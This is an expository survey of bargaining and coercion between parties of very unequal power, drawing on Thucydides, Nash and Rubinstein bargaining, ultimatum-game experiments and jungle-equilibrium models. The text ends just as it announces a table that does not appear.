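# Bargaining and trade between parties of extremely unequal power

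## What makes one party far stronger than another, and what can it do with that strength?

The study of bargaining between very unequal parties covers how they divide what they can gain from each other, and when the stronger one simply takes what it wants. The oldest statement of the problem is probably a scene in Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens landed some 3,400 soldiers on Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war, and sent envoys to its leaders before doing any damage. In the translation that Fordham University hosts, the envoys say that justice is a matter for equals, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They still offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute, telling the Melians that "we should gain by not destroying you". The Melians asked to remain neutral,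 and the Athenians refused. After a siege that lasted into the winter, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists of their own.

A party that can do anything still has to choose what to do. Much of what the envoys say is an argument about which course would serve Athens best, although people often quote their line about the strong as if it settled the matter. They held that collecting tribute from Melos was better for Athens than destroying it, and that destroying it was better than leaving it neutral, because Athens' other subjects would take a free Melos as a sign of weakness. Thucydides was in exile at the time and composed the exchange himself, so it is evidence of how a contemporary understood the problem rather than a record of what was said.

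### Four ways to be stronger

One party can be stronger than another because it has better alternatives to a deal, can wait longer or commit itself to a position, produces more, or can take what it wants without the other's consent. These advantages often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses the sale of a house as an example. Aruna will not sell for less than £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, which is the total the two gain if they trade. While they haggle, Aruna still lives in the house and Mohan does without it. What each side gets during the haggling is the disagreement point, which Muthoo calls the "inside option". An outside option is what a side gets by leaving the bargaining for good, such as the price in a firm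 offer to Aruna from another buyer.

If the two are equally eager to settle, they will probably split the surplus and agree on £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 doesn't change the price, because Mohan knows that Aruna would rather sell to him at £60,000 than carry out a threat to leave. A rival offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000. So an outside option strengthens a party only when it is better than the deal they would have reached without it, and Aruna needs no wealth, skill or force to have one.

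Muthoo's account of marriage shows why the disagreement point is different from the outside option. The outside option is divorce, and the disagreement point is continuing to live together and quarrel. If divorce is a poor prospect for both spouses, the one who minds the quarrels less gets the better terms. The terms depend on the prospect of divorce instead, and not on tolerance for quarrels, if divorce becomes attractive to one of them.

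Patience is a separate source of bargaining strength. It can be measured by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next period. At a yearly factor of 0.95, a pound next year is worth 95 pence now. Someone who needs the rent this week has a much lower discount factor. The long-term unemployed are in this position and may accept almost any wage, however good they are at the work. An organisation can also make waiting easier for itself. Before its confrontation with the miners' union, Britain's Coal Board under Margaret Thatcher's government built up a year's stock of coal. This made a strike easier to withstand, though it did not make the mines more productive or supply other miners to hire.

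Commitment, like patience, is a way to avoid having to give in. Muthoo gives Thomas Schelling's example of union leaders who persuade their members that the firm can pay $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The leaders then cannot settle for $1.60 without losing their posts, and the employer knows it. This commitment helps them as long as backing down really would hurt them badly. If the employer has made the same kind of commitment to a lower figure, the two sides may deadlock.

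High productivity tends to bring high pay in a market with secure property, but this relation can reverse where property is insecure. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give the example of warriors and lords who lived better than the peasants who fed them. They reason that a good farmer gives up more grain than a bad one for the same time spent on weapons, so the good farmer arms less and ends up with less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) derive this result formally in *Economics of Conflict*. The historical example is consistent with the model but does not test it, since lords and peasants differed in much besides their farming, and Skaperdas and Vaidya call the reversal only a tendency. Wealth is not a reliable sign of strength either. According to Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they put relatively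 more into the fight, unless conflict is decisive enough to favour the rich.

The remaining source of strength is the power to take, which is the ability to seize goods or labour without the other side's consent. In the CORE Econ textbook unit *Institutions, power, and inequality*, Angela farms and Bruno does not, but Bruno is heavily armed and can set both her hours and her share. If she works eight hours a day, she grows 9 bushels of grain and needs 3.5 to survive, so he can take 5.5 and still have her labour in future. Yet Bruno's outside option is about as bad as it could be. He keeps Angela alive only because nobody else can farm the land and he would get nothing without her. If the law then gives Bruno the land but forbids him to use the gun, he has to make Angela an offer she will accept, and any advantage he keeps depends on what she would have to live on if she refused.

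A stronger party can take from a weaker one without using violence. Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, describes an undocumented day labourer whose employer cheats her of her wages. She cannot realistically go to court, so the employer can get the work without paying for it. Drawing on the sociologist Richard Emerson, Ertürk defines power by the gap between each side's best and second-best options. The side that would lose less by going elsewhere is the stronger. This definition is useful because it covers so many cases, but its breadth can also mislead. A worker with no other job offer and a worker whose employer has locked up her passport both face a wide gap, though only the first is free to go home.

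The outcome of bargaining depends on each side's fallback, or disagreement point, which is what it is left with if they don't agree. Bowles and Chen note in a chapter on the subject that each side therefore has a reason to spend resources on improving its own fallback or worsening the other's. An employer with many applicants is in a strong position because its own fallback is good. Coercion, which means obtaining work or goods by threatening to make the other party worse off, works by worsening the weak party's fallback.

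A threat to ruin someone strengthens a party's bargaining position only if that party would gain by carrying it out. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. The policeman could send the thief to prison, but he would then get no bribe. The thief knows this, so if they are equally patient, each gets half a million, however long the prison sentence would be.

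The bribe is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be fair or maximize the surplus. If the day labourer's next-best option is even worse than working for a cheat, she comes back and the employer cheats again. In Ertürk's model, this can continue for as long as the employer prefers it, even though honest dealing would give the two of them more in total.

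### Trade, compel, displace or leave alone

Suppose the strong party can take whatever it wants. It can pay the weak party for its work, force it to work, remove it and use its land (displacement), or leave it alone. The following numbers are hypothetical, and one period is a year.

When the weak party works freely, it produces 100 a year and accepts 45, which leaves the strong party 55. Under compulsion it produces only 70. The strong party must leave it 30 for subsistence, the least it needs to survive and keep producing, and spend 25 on guards, so the strong party keeps 15. The land without its people yields 20 a year, and removing them costs 200 once. Leaving them alone brings in nothing and costs nothing.

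The strong party needs a discount factor, here 0.95, to compare a yearly income with a one-off cost. An income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today.

| Choice | Income each year | One-off cost | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 100 − 45 = 55 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Compel | 70 − 30 − 25 = 15 | 0 | 300 |
| Displace | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

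Trade is worth much more to the strong party than displacement. Displacement would be better only if the empty land yielded more than 65 a year, since 20 × 65 − 200 = 1,100. Of that 65, 55 would replace the lost income from trade and 10 would cover the cost of removal, because 200 paid once is equivalent to 10 a year. The weak party is therefore safe here mostly because it is useful, with the difficulty of removing it adding only a little protection.

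The threshold of 65, the yield above which displacement pays, falls as the strong party becomes more patient, because the cost of displacement comes first and the returns come later. At a discount factor of 0.8, an income of 1 a year is worth only 5 today, so the removal cost is equivalent to 40 a year and the land would have to yield more than 95 before displacement paid. Patience can therefore make the strong party a more dangerous neighbour, though it may well also help it to keep its promises. Better terms for the weak party lower the threshold too. If the weak party held out for 80 instead of 45, trade would bring the strong party only 20, and it would pay to clear land that yielded more than 30.

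These comparisons assume that trade is possible. If the weak party refuses to trade, or has no reason to believe that the strong party will pay, the strong party's best remaining choice is compulsion, which yields 15 a year, or displacement if the land yields more than 25. At these numbers, compulsion would be worse than trade even if guards were free, since it would yield only 70 − 30 = 40. With guards at 25, compulsion is better only if the weak party insists on more than 85. Any price between 30 and 85 leaves the strong party better off than compulsion would and the weak party above subsistence.

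The table leaves out third parties, who mattered at Melos. The Athenians offered the Melians something like trade, though under threat, and the Melians' refusal removed the trade row from the table. The envoys' reasoning then depended on the other islanders whom Athens ruled. If a free Melos encouraged them to rebel, leaving it alone would harm Athens, and destroying it would be worth more than its land. Muthoo's policeman would be in a similar position if he expected to catch more thieves, because a reputation for reporting people might be worth the loss of one bribe. It is doubtful that the destruction of Melos frightened anyone into obedience. Athens lost a great expedition in Sicily a few years later, revolts followed across its empire, and in 405 BC a Spartan general expelled the Athenian colonists from Melos and brought back the surviving Melians.

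The example takes its numbers as given, but each is open to dispute. The 45 depends on how bargaining goes when the strong party needs the weak party's consent. Biologists study a similar figure in animal groups, where a dominant animal may have to let a subordinate do some of the breeding to keep it from leaving. It is also an open question whether a 45 accepted under threat can last, and whether it is fair. The 30 is what the weak party keeps if the strong party takes all it can without losing its worker, and resistance might raise that amount. The 100 requires people to keep producing despite a potential robber nearby, and whether they do may depend on whether the strong party protects those it takes from.

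Whether forcing people to work is more profitable than hiring them depends on the 70 and the 25 for guards. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. It guarantees a gain from trading, but not that the gain exceeds what the land would yield with the weak party gone, which is why the comparison between the 55 from trade and the 20 from the land matters. The 0.95 affects whether a strong party that could keep the whole harvest will hand over the 45 it promised. If the gap in power widens, the 25 for guards and the 200 for removal are likely to fall, and the 20 may rise.

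## How much does the weak party get when the strong party needs its consent?

A strong party that needs consent has to leave the weak party at least as well off as it would be with no deal. Anything above that minimum is open to bargaining, and in the standard models the weak party gets anywhere from half of the surplus to almost none. In these models, unlike models of bargaining backed by war, neither side can take anything by force, so strength means having better alternatives, being able to wait, or controlling how the bargaining is conducted.

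### Splitting the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing gains between two sides that must agree on the division. He listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all, without modeling offers and counteroffers. First, the settlement should leave no gain unclaimed. Second, two sides in identical positions should do equally well. Third, changing the units of either side's utility, which is a number for how much it values an outcome, should make no difference. Fourth, removing options that the two would not have chosen should not change their choice. The rule is to multiply the two sides' gains over their disagreement points and pick the division with the largest product.

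If there is 100 to divide and neither side gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), where x is one side's share. This is largest when x is 50. Rasmusen also reaches an even split, in a model where being tough risks a breakdown. The side with the bigger share loses more if talks fail, so it has less reason to be tough.

Poverty can reduce a party's share under Nash's rule, although the rule does not directly reward wealth. The first few pounds usually matter more to a poor person than the next few. Suppose the weak party's utility is the square root of the amount x it receives, while the strong party values every pound equally. Nash's rule then maximizes √x × (100 − x), and the weak party gets only 33.3 of the 100 pounds. Muthoo explains this kind of result by attitudes to risk, because the more cautious side is keener to avoid a breakdown and the other side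 can exploit that.

Economists often represent larger differences in strength by dropping the condition that identical positions bring equal gains. They give the two sides weights that add up to 1, and raise each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the two results together. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) includes a short calculation showing that each side's gain is then its weight times the surplus. A weak party with a weight of 0.01 gets 1 out of a surplus of 100.

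If the weak party would instead have 10 without a deal, and the strong party would still have nothing, the surplus is only 90 and the weak party gets 10 + 0.01 × 90 = 10.9. Adding 10 to its disagreement payoff raises what it gets by 9.9, whereas doubling its original bargaining weight would have raised it by only 1. A party this weak therefore benefits far more from having a better alternative to a deal than from bargaining better.

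### Patience and the right to make offers

The weight of 0.01 describes a weak bargaining position but doesn't explain it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) offers an explanation. In its model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and after each rejection both wait a round before the next offer. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available at every point in the game, given the other's plan, so empty threats have no effect.

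Let d1 be the discount factor of the player who proposes first and d2 that of the other. Suppose the first player keeps x whenever it proposes, and the second keeps y whenever it proposes. The first player has to offer just enough to make refusal pointless. By refusing, the second player could have y one round later, which is worth d2·y now, so 1 − x = d2·y. The same reasoning applied to the second player's offers gives 1 − y = d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

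x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If the strong party proposes first and the discount factors are 0.99 for the strong party and 0.5 for the weak party, x is 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99, and the weak party gets about 1 percent. If the weak party proposes first, it gets about 2 percent. The strong party's only advantage in this game is that it can wait. In the next table, the strong party's discount factor is still 0.99 and it proposes first.

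| Weak party's discount factor | Weak party's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.7 |
| 0.98 | 32.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |

A party that loses 2 percent of the value in each round of delay already gets only a third if its opponent loses 1 percent. The discount factor of 0.5 in the bottom row is extreme. If offers come a day apart, it fits a starving person better than one who is merely poor.

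The result is more extreme when each round of bargaining costs each side a fixed sum. Rubinstein proves that if the side that proposes first has the lower cost, it gets everything being divided, even if the difference in costs is tiny.

The weak party's share also depends on whether it can make offers. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) analyses a game in which only one player can propose and both prefer to settle sooner. Let M be the most the other player could get in any equilibrium. If M were above zero, the proposer would never have to offer that much, because a player who refuses can get at most M in the next round, which is worth less than M today. M must therefore be zero, and the proposer takes everything even if the other player is almost perfectly patient. If the players instead take turns proposing up to a fixed last round and don't mind delay, whoever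 proposes in that round takes everything. A strong party that can set the procedure may therefore not need to be more patient than the weak party.

### When another offer helps

As with the rival offers for Aruna's house, an outside option helps the weak party only if it is better than the deal that party would get anyway. Economists call this the outside-option principle. Suppose a worker is so impatient that she would get 1 out of 100. If she could take another job worth 10, the employer would have to pay her 10, but no more. If the 10 were instead income she could live on during the talks, she would get 10.9, because she would also get her 1 percent of the remaining 90.

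An outside option helps a party only if it is worth more than what the party would otherwise get. A modest second offer can therefore matter a lot to a very weak party that would otherwise get 1, even if it is too small to help a party that would otherwise get 50.

Economists once commonly used the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's rule. If two equally patient parties divide 100 and one has an outside option of 40, this method gives that party 70, which is its 40 plus half of the remaining 60. Under the outside-option principle it gets 50, because it would not credibly threaten to give up 50 for 40. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the principle performed well against the older method.

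Later evidence was less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often wasted part of what they could have gained. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour differed more where the theory predicted larger differences. The theory seems to predict which way an advantage shifts the terms better than it predicts the terms themselves.

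The principle is also less secure when the outside option is another negotiation instead of a firm offer. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can approach either of two buyers. Suppose the first values the good at 100 and the second at 80. According to the principle, the seller should get 80 from the first buyer, since she could get nearly that from the second. Yet when the players are very patient, any price from 50 to 100 can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The price can be low if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round, because the buyers then barely compete. It can be high if the first buyer expects that a refusal would send the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the price of 80 by ruling out extreme versions of both patterns.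 A worker with two possible employers may therefore gain little from the second if both expect her to keep going back to the first.

### Choosing a threat before bargaining

So far the disagreement point has been fixed. In 1953 Nash published a game in which the two sides choose it. Each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The two then bargain, and their disagreement point is the result of carrying out both threats.

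Suppose a large retailer and a small supplier have 100 to divide and would both get nothing without a deal. They split it equally. Now suppose the retailer commits to promoting a rival product if talks fail, which changes the disagreement payoffs to −10 for the retailer and −60 for the supplier. A deal now leaves the two of them 170 better off in total than no deal, and each gains half of that, or 85. The retailer ends up with 75 and the supplier with 25.

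The threat moved 25 from the supplier to the retailer although nobody carried it out. When both sides value each pound they are dividing equally, a threat helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would cost the other side more. The supplier could respond with a threat that would cost the retailer 5 and itself 20, but this would reduce its own share to 17.5. A party with much less to lose and more ways to do damage has a large advantage in this game.

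This result depends on Nash's assumption that both sides must carry out their threats if talks fail. Muthoo's corrupt policeman cannot use the prospect of prison to demand more than half the stolen money, because nothing binds him to report the thief. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, drop this assumption and let the two sides choose how to treat each other in each period without a deal. If both are patient enough, the game can have many equilibria, including some with wasteful delay even though both sides are fully informed and rational. Other versions of the game have only one equilibrium, with immediate agreement. Without commitment, no simple formula relates a party's ability to do harm to the terms it gets.

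### What people do with low offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept even the smallest positive amount and the proposer would keep nearly everything. Osborne and Rubinstein report that, with $100 to divide, about half of proposers choose an even split and only about 11 percent offer $0 or $1. They suggest that some people prefer an equal division and that many reject low offers because they find them insulting. Camerer (2003) reports in *Behavioral Game Theory* that responders reject about half of offers below 20 percent of the total.

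In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other, who has no right to reject the offer. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, pooled the published experiments and found that people gave away about 28 percent on average, while more than a third gave nothing. Some of the generosity in ultimatum games therefore probably comes from fear of rejection, but much of it remains when the other player cannot reject the offer.

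Higher stakes make low offers harder to refuse. Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero at the largest sum. Rejecting an insulting offer to punish the proposer means giving up far more money when the offer is a tenth of several months' pay than when it is a tenth of a small sum.

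Pride is unreliable protection for a weak party, because the party is likely to be most willing to refuse when little is at stake, and a rich opponent can choose to bargain over something the weak party cannot do without. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the prediction of a 1 percent share in small bargains between strangers, but much weaker evidence against it where one side's livelihood depends on the deal.

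### Consent in dire need

A starving person may agree to almost anything, which raises the question of how much that agreement matters morally. In *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, Guzmán and Munger (2019) say that the stronger party has "unconscionable bargaining power" when the weaker party is in dire need, with a disastrous outside option, and the two sides' outside options are severely unequal. In one of their cases, a wealthy American woman with kidney failure, whose husband has already volunteered to give her one of his kidneys, offers to buy one from a peasant whose family is starving. She threatens nobody, but the peasant's family will starve if he refuses her terms.

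Guzmán and Munger don't conclude that such trades are wrong, since blocking the sale would leave the family to starve. Instead, they require the stronger party to trade, and to bargain as if the weaker party had a better alternative than it has, though nobody has to trade at a loss.

They apply this to a problem from John Locke, in which a ship that has lost all its anchors meets one with an anchor to spare. In a version with hypothetical numbers, each ship is worth 10,000 in port, and its chance of sinking is 40 percent with no anchor, 10 percent with one and 5 percent with two. Before a sale, the ship in distress is worth 6,000 on average and the other ship 9,500. After a sale, each is worth 9,000, not counting the payment. The anchor is therefore worth 3,000 to the buyer and 500 to the seller, ignoring what an anchor costs in port and the risk that the payment sinks too.

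The just price depends on how much disparity an observer will tolerate. Someone who accepts any disparity would allow a price of up to 3,000. Someone else might think the weaker ship needs an alternative worth at least 80 percent of the stronger ship's 9,500. That person would insist that the weaker ship end up with at least 7,600, so the price could be no higher than 1,400. If the threshold were 90 percent, the only just price would be 500, which exactly covers the seller's loss. In both stricter cases, the seller is not allowed to sail away.

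One objection is that this leaves the most important number to the observer. Guzmán and Munger reply that the theory still constrains moral judgments, because an observer has to apply the same standard to every case. Consistency has some value, but it doesn't determine whether the captain should charge 500 or 3,000. The theory also can give a weak party a larger share of the surplus only if there is a surplus to share. In another of their cases, a penniless man begs a baker for bread. He has nothing to trade, so the theory does not apply to him, and any duty to feed him has to come from elsewhere.

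### Comparing gains between a slug and a galaxy

Even "share the gains equally" becomes unclear when the parties differ enough in scale. Stuart Armstrong's post *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy* imagines a galactic republic that meets a slug whose only possession may be a leaf. They could put their utilities on a common scale and choose the outcome with the highest total, but choosing the scale is difficult. If each side's best attainable outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0, the slug's wishes count for as much as the republic's, and a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug.

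Armstrong proposes scaling each side's utility so that it is 0 when there is no deal and 1 when that side controls everything the other could decide. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, while the slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the republic, and the scale counts both gains as 1. Adding the two utilities therefore gives nearly all the weight to the republic, which Armstrong considers appropriate given its power.

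Commenters found that this goes too far. In an example from Wei Dai, two people value resources in direct proportion to the amount, and one starts with slightly more. The richer person's utility gets slightly more weight per unit, so the total is highest when that person has everything. Another commenter pointed out that a person might refuse a gift that benefits both, because it would make the other the richer of the two. Armstrong accepted the calculation, but replied that someone who had no idea whom they would meet could expect to gain from the rule on average. He also noted that the rule could be restricted to deals that leave neither side worse off. The argument about average gains is weak when power is extremely unequal, because a very weak party has a fairly good idea that it will be the weaker one.

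Nash's rule needs no common scale, because multiplying either side's utility by any positive number leaves the chosen division unchanged. It also never leaves a side below its disagreement point, so the republic would never pay more for the leaf than it was worth to the republic. But the rule doesn't show which side gained more. The price of a leaf might mean nothing to the republic and buy the slug a lifetime's food. An equal split in money could then give the slug nearly all of the benefit, while a split that equalized the benefit would give the slug almost no money. Any claim that a party to such an unequal bargain got a fair share of the gains therefore depends on some view about how to compare the two sides' gains.

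### How small the weak party's gain can become

If the strong party does not know what the weak party would accept, it can lose the trade by pressing for nearly all the surplus. Suppose some work is worth 100 to an employer, and the lowest wage a worker would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the worker knows that figure. An employer who can make one final offer does best on average by offering 50, since a higher wage is more likely to be accepted but leaves too little profit when it is. A worker whose minimum is above 50 turns the offer down, although a wage between that minimum and 100 would have benefited both sides.

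Loertscher and Marx show more generally that when the ranges of the two sides' possible values for the good overlap, bargaining cannot be fully efficient unless bargaining power is equal. The inefficiency disappears when the gains from trade are large enough. If the work is worth 200 to the employer, the best offer is 100, and every worker accepts. Workers with low costs then benefit because the employer doesn't know their costs. A worker whose cost is 20 gains 80.

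An employer that knew the lowest wage each worker would accept could pay barely more than that and still get the work done. The models of Nash and Rubinstein assume this kind of knowledge. In them, the weak party's gain shrinks towards zero as its weight falls towards zero, or as the strong party's discount factor rises towards 1 while the weak party's stays the same. The two still agree at once, because the weak party prefers even a tiny gain to none. If they are dividing 100, and the weak party has a disagreement payoff of 10 and a weight of 0.0001, the weak party gets 10.009 and the strong party gets 89.991.

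## What does the weak party keep when the strong party can take by force?

When the strong party can seize goods, the weak party cannot protect itself by refusing a bad deal. What the weak party keeps depends on how much the strong party wants and what the strong party must give up to take it.

### Free seizure

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models the simplest case, in which taking by force uses no resources. People are strictly ranked by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. A stronger person can take anything a weaker person has, and the weaker person gives way without a fight. Each person can consume only a limited amount. The society is in a "jungle equilibrium" when nobody can do better by taking what a weaker person holds or what is unclaimed.

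Suppose Ada is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cleo. There are three houses, and each person can live in only one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Hill | Forest | River |
| Ben | Hill | River | Forest |
| Cleo | River | Hill | Forest |

Ada takes the hill house. Ben wants it too, but he cannot take it from her, so he takes the river house. Cleo gets the forest house, her last choice. No other arrangement is stable, because Ada would take the hill house from whoever had it, and Ben would then take the river house from Cleo.

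This outcome is efficient, meaning no change would help one person without hurting another. Ada has her favourite house, so moving would hurt her. If she stays, the only possible change is a swap between Ben and Cleo, which would hurt Ben because he prefers the house he has. The same argument works for any number of people.

Economists often recommend markets because they are efficient, and Piccione and Rubinstein built their model partly to test that recommendation. In one example, merchants use gold to buy houses from a chief who has no other use for the houses. If ranking the merchants by wealth gives the same order as ranking them by strength, each ends up with the same house in this market as in the jungle, where the strong take by force. Rubinstein, who says he is not arguing for the jungle, concludes that the appeal of either system depends on whether we approve of how people got their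 wealth or strength.

Which house Cleo gets depends on what the two stronger people like. If she had liked the forest house best, she would have had her first choice despite being the weakest. Strength does not guarantee wealth either. If Ada's favourite were a hut that everyone else ranked last, she could be the poorest of the three at market prices.

When people can divide the goods, the weak get only what the strong cannot use. If there are ten loaves and nobody can eat more than four, Ada, the strongest, takes four, Ben takes four and Cleo, the weakest, gets two. If there are only eight loaves, Cleo gets none, since the model does not guarantee anyone enough to survive.

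Without a limit on consumption, Ada takes all ten loaves. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. But they accept that the desire for wealth has no such limit, since people also want wealth for status and influence. The limit therefore protects Cleo if Ada only wants bread to eat, but not if Ada can sell it or feed an army with it.

The outcome may no longer be efficient once somebody has to produce the goods. Suppose Ada can heat her house equally well by burning wood or grain. If she burns the grain, Cleo loses food that Ada could have spared without being worse off. Piccione points out that a strong person who chooses how to produce things may ignore such effects on the weak. The basic model also assumes that the loaves already exist. If Cleo has to bake them and expects Ada to take them, she has little reason to bake. Ada may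 then have a reason to take less if she wants bread next year.

The strict ranking of individual strength also leaves out alliances. If Ben and Cleo can defeat Ada together, the ranking does not determine who gets the hill house.

### Gifts and trade in the jungle

The weak party can live on the strong party's leftovers only if the strong party gives them up. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) analyse a case like the following in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*. There are two sacks of flour and one of sugar, and Ada, the stronger party, uses flour and sugar only in equal amounts. She takes one sack of each. The second sack of flour is useless to her, but she loses nothing by keeping it, and Cleo cannot take it from her. Every outcome in which Ada keeps some or all of that sack is stable, even though Cleo could have eaten the flour, and only a gift from Ada would remove the waste.

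Sometimes a gift isn't enough, and the strong party can help the weak one without loss only through a swap. Suppose there is one sack of flour and one of sugar. Ada, the stronger, can hold one sack's worth in total and doesn't care what is in it, while Cleo prefers a mixture. If Ada takes all the sugar, Cleo has only flour. Swapping half a sack of sugar for half a sack of flour would leave Ada no worse off and raise Cleo's utility in the example from 1 to about 1.41. Houba and colleagues leave open whether Ada has any reason to agree. They say such cases are exceptional because the strong person must be exactly indifferent to the swap.

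Their paper also fills a gap in the definition of a jungle equilibrium, which only covers taking from one weaker person at a time. If Ada wants a pair of shoes, but Ben has the left shoe and Cleo has the right, she takes neither under the original definition because a single shoe is no use to her. If she can take from several weaker people at once, she takes both.

In these examples, the strong person has no use for what the weak person gains. Voluntary trade matters more when the strong person can seize some goods but not all of them. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) study two people who share 4 units of each of two goods. The strong person can first impose any division within a limit set by her power, and then the two trade. Her utility is the product of the amounts she has of the two goods, so she likes a balanced bundle. The weak person does too.

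If the strong person planned only to consume what she seized, she would take 2 units of the first good and 2.67 of the second. If the weak person could then dictate the terms of trade, he would offer just enough to leave her no worse off, and he would end up with about 1.69 units of each good.

If the strong person can dictate the terms instead, she does better by first seizing 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. Consuming this bundle would give her a utility of only 4 instead of 5.33, but seizing it leaves the weak person with 3 units of one good and none of the other. He is then so badly off that he will accept 0.75 of each in trade, and she ends up with 3.25 of each. The seizure works like the threats in Nash's 1953 game, where a party accepts a worse fallback for itself to worsen the other side's even more. A weak party can therefore lose a great deal even when it gives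 up most of what it loses by agreement.

### When the strong have to give a reason

Most societies expect powerful people to justify what they take. *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) adds this requirement to the model. A person has a justified claim to a house if at least one accepted criterion, such as wealth or age, ranks them above everyone else competing for it, including its current occupant. If several people have justified claims, the strongest person among them gets the house.

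The effect depends heavily on the criteria. If strength is an accepted criterion, the outcome is the same as in the jungle. It is also the same if people can justify anything by saying "I am who I am", since everybody then has a justified claim to everything. If age is the only criterion and no two people are the same age, strength makes no difference, and the oldest person chooses first. If Cleo is the oldest, followed by Ada and then Ben, Cleo gets the river house, Ada the hill house and Ben the forest house.

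Adding a second criterion can leave no stable outcome. Suppose the ages stay the same, but people can also appeal to wealth. Ben is the richest, followed by Ada and then Cleo. Ada is still the strongest, but she now ranks second on both criteria.

If the three start from the jungle outcome and anyone who makes a successful claim swaps houses with the person displaced, a series of claims can return everyone to the house they started with. Ben and Cleo both prefer the hill house to their own. Ada is neither the richest nor the oldest of the three, so she cannot justify keeping it. Ben can claim it as the richest and is stronger than Cleo, so he takes it and Ada moves to the river. She prefers the forest house and is both richer and stronger than Cleo, so she takes it and Cleo moves to the river. Cleo now has her favourite house and no longer wants the one on the hill. Ada's only rival for the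 hill house is Ben, and she is older and stronger than he is, so she takes it back and Ben moves to the forest. Ben then claims the river house as the richer of the two, and Cleo moves back to the forest.

In another of Rubinstein and Yıldız's examples, with four people, a stable outcome exists, but it leaves two people each living in the house that the other prefers. Both would gain by swapping, but they cannot, because one of them would then have a house that two others also want. He outranks each rival on some criterion, but no single criterion ranks him above both, so he could not justify keeping the house.

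Rubinstein and Yıldız find that the jungle outcome survives the need for justification if each person has at least one accepted criterion on which they outrank everyone weaker. Ada does not, because Ben is richer and Cleo is older. When the condition fails, there are usually some preferences for which no efficient equilibrium exists.

When the rules let each person justify a claim against everyone weaker, the strong can keep what they would have taken by force anyway. A rule best protects a weak person when it ranks that person highly and the strong cannot appeal to a different rule.

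### When fighting costs something

Ada's victims give way without resisting, but real victims may fight back, and resources spent on fighting can't be used for production. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas modeled this choice between fighting and producing, and *To Prey or Not to Prey?* (Wittenberg 2008) solved a general version of their model.

Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. A unit of resources used for production yields one unit of output. All the output goes into a common pool, and the two sides split it according to their fighting efforts. If the strong party puts F into fighting and the weak party puts in G, the strong party gets the share

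Fᵐ/(Fᵐ + Gᵐ).

This share can stand for the chance of winning everything or for the portion each side gets under the threat of a fight. The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as the other gets twice the other's share when m is 1, and eight times the other's share when m is 3.

Suppose the strong party has 99 units of resources, the weak party has 1, and m is 1. The weak party puts everything into fighting. Used for production, its single unit would barely increase the pool, but used for fighting, it wins a share of everything the strong party produces. The strong party then chooses F to maximize

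F/(F + 1) × (99 − F).

Spending more on fighting raises the strong party's share but lowers its output. Its best choice is where the two effects balance, which gives F² + 2F − 99 = 0, so F, its spending on fighting, is 9. The strong party then produces 90 and keeps nine tenths, or 81, and the weak party gets the other 9. Spending 10 on fighting would leave the strong party with slightly less, about 80.9, because the larger share would not make up for the lost output.

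The weak party has finished with nine times what it started with, an example of Hirshleifer's paradox of power. This happens because the strong party gives up a lot of output by fighting, while the weak party has almost nothing better to do with its resources.

The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of inequality. The two sides always start with a combined 100 units, so peaceful production would yield 100.

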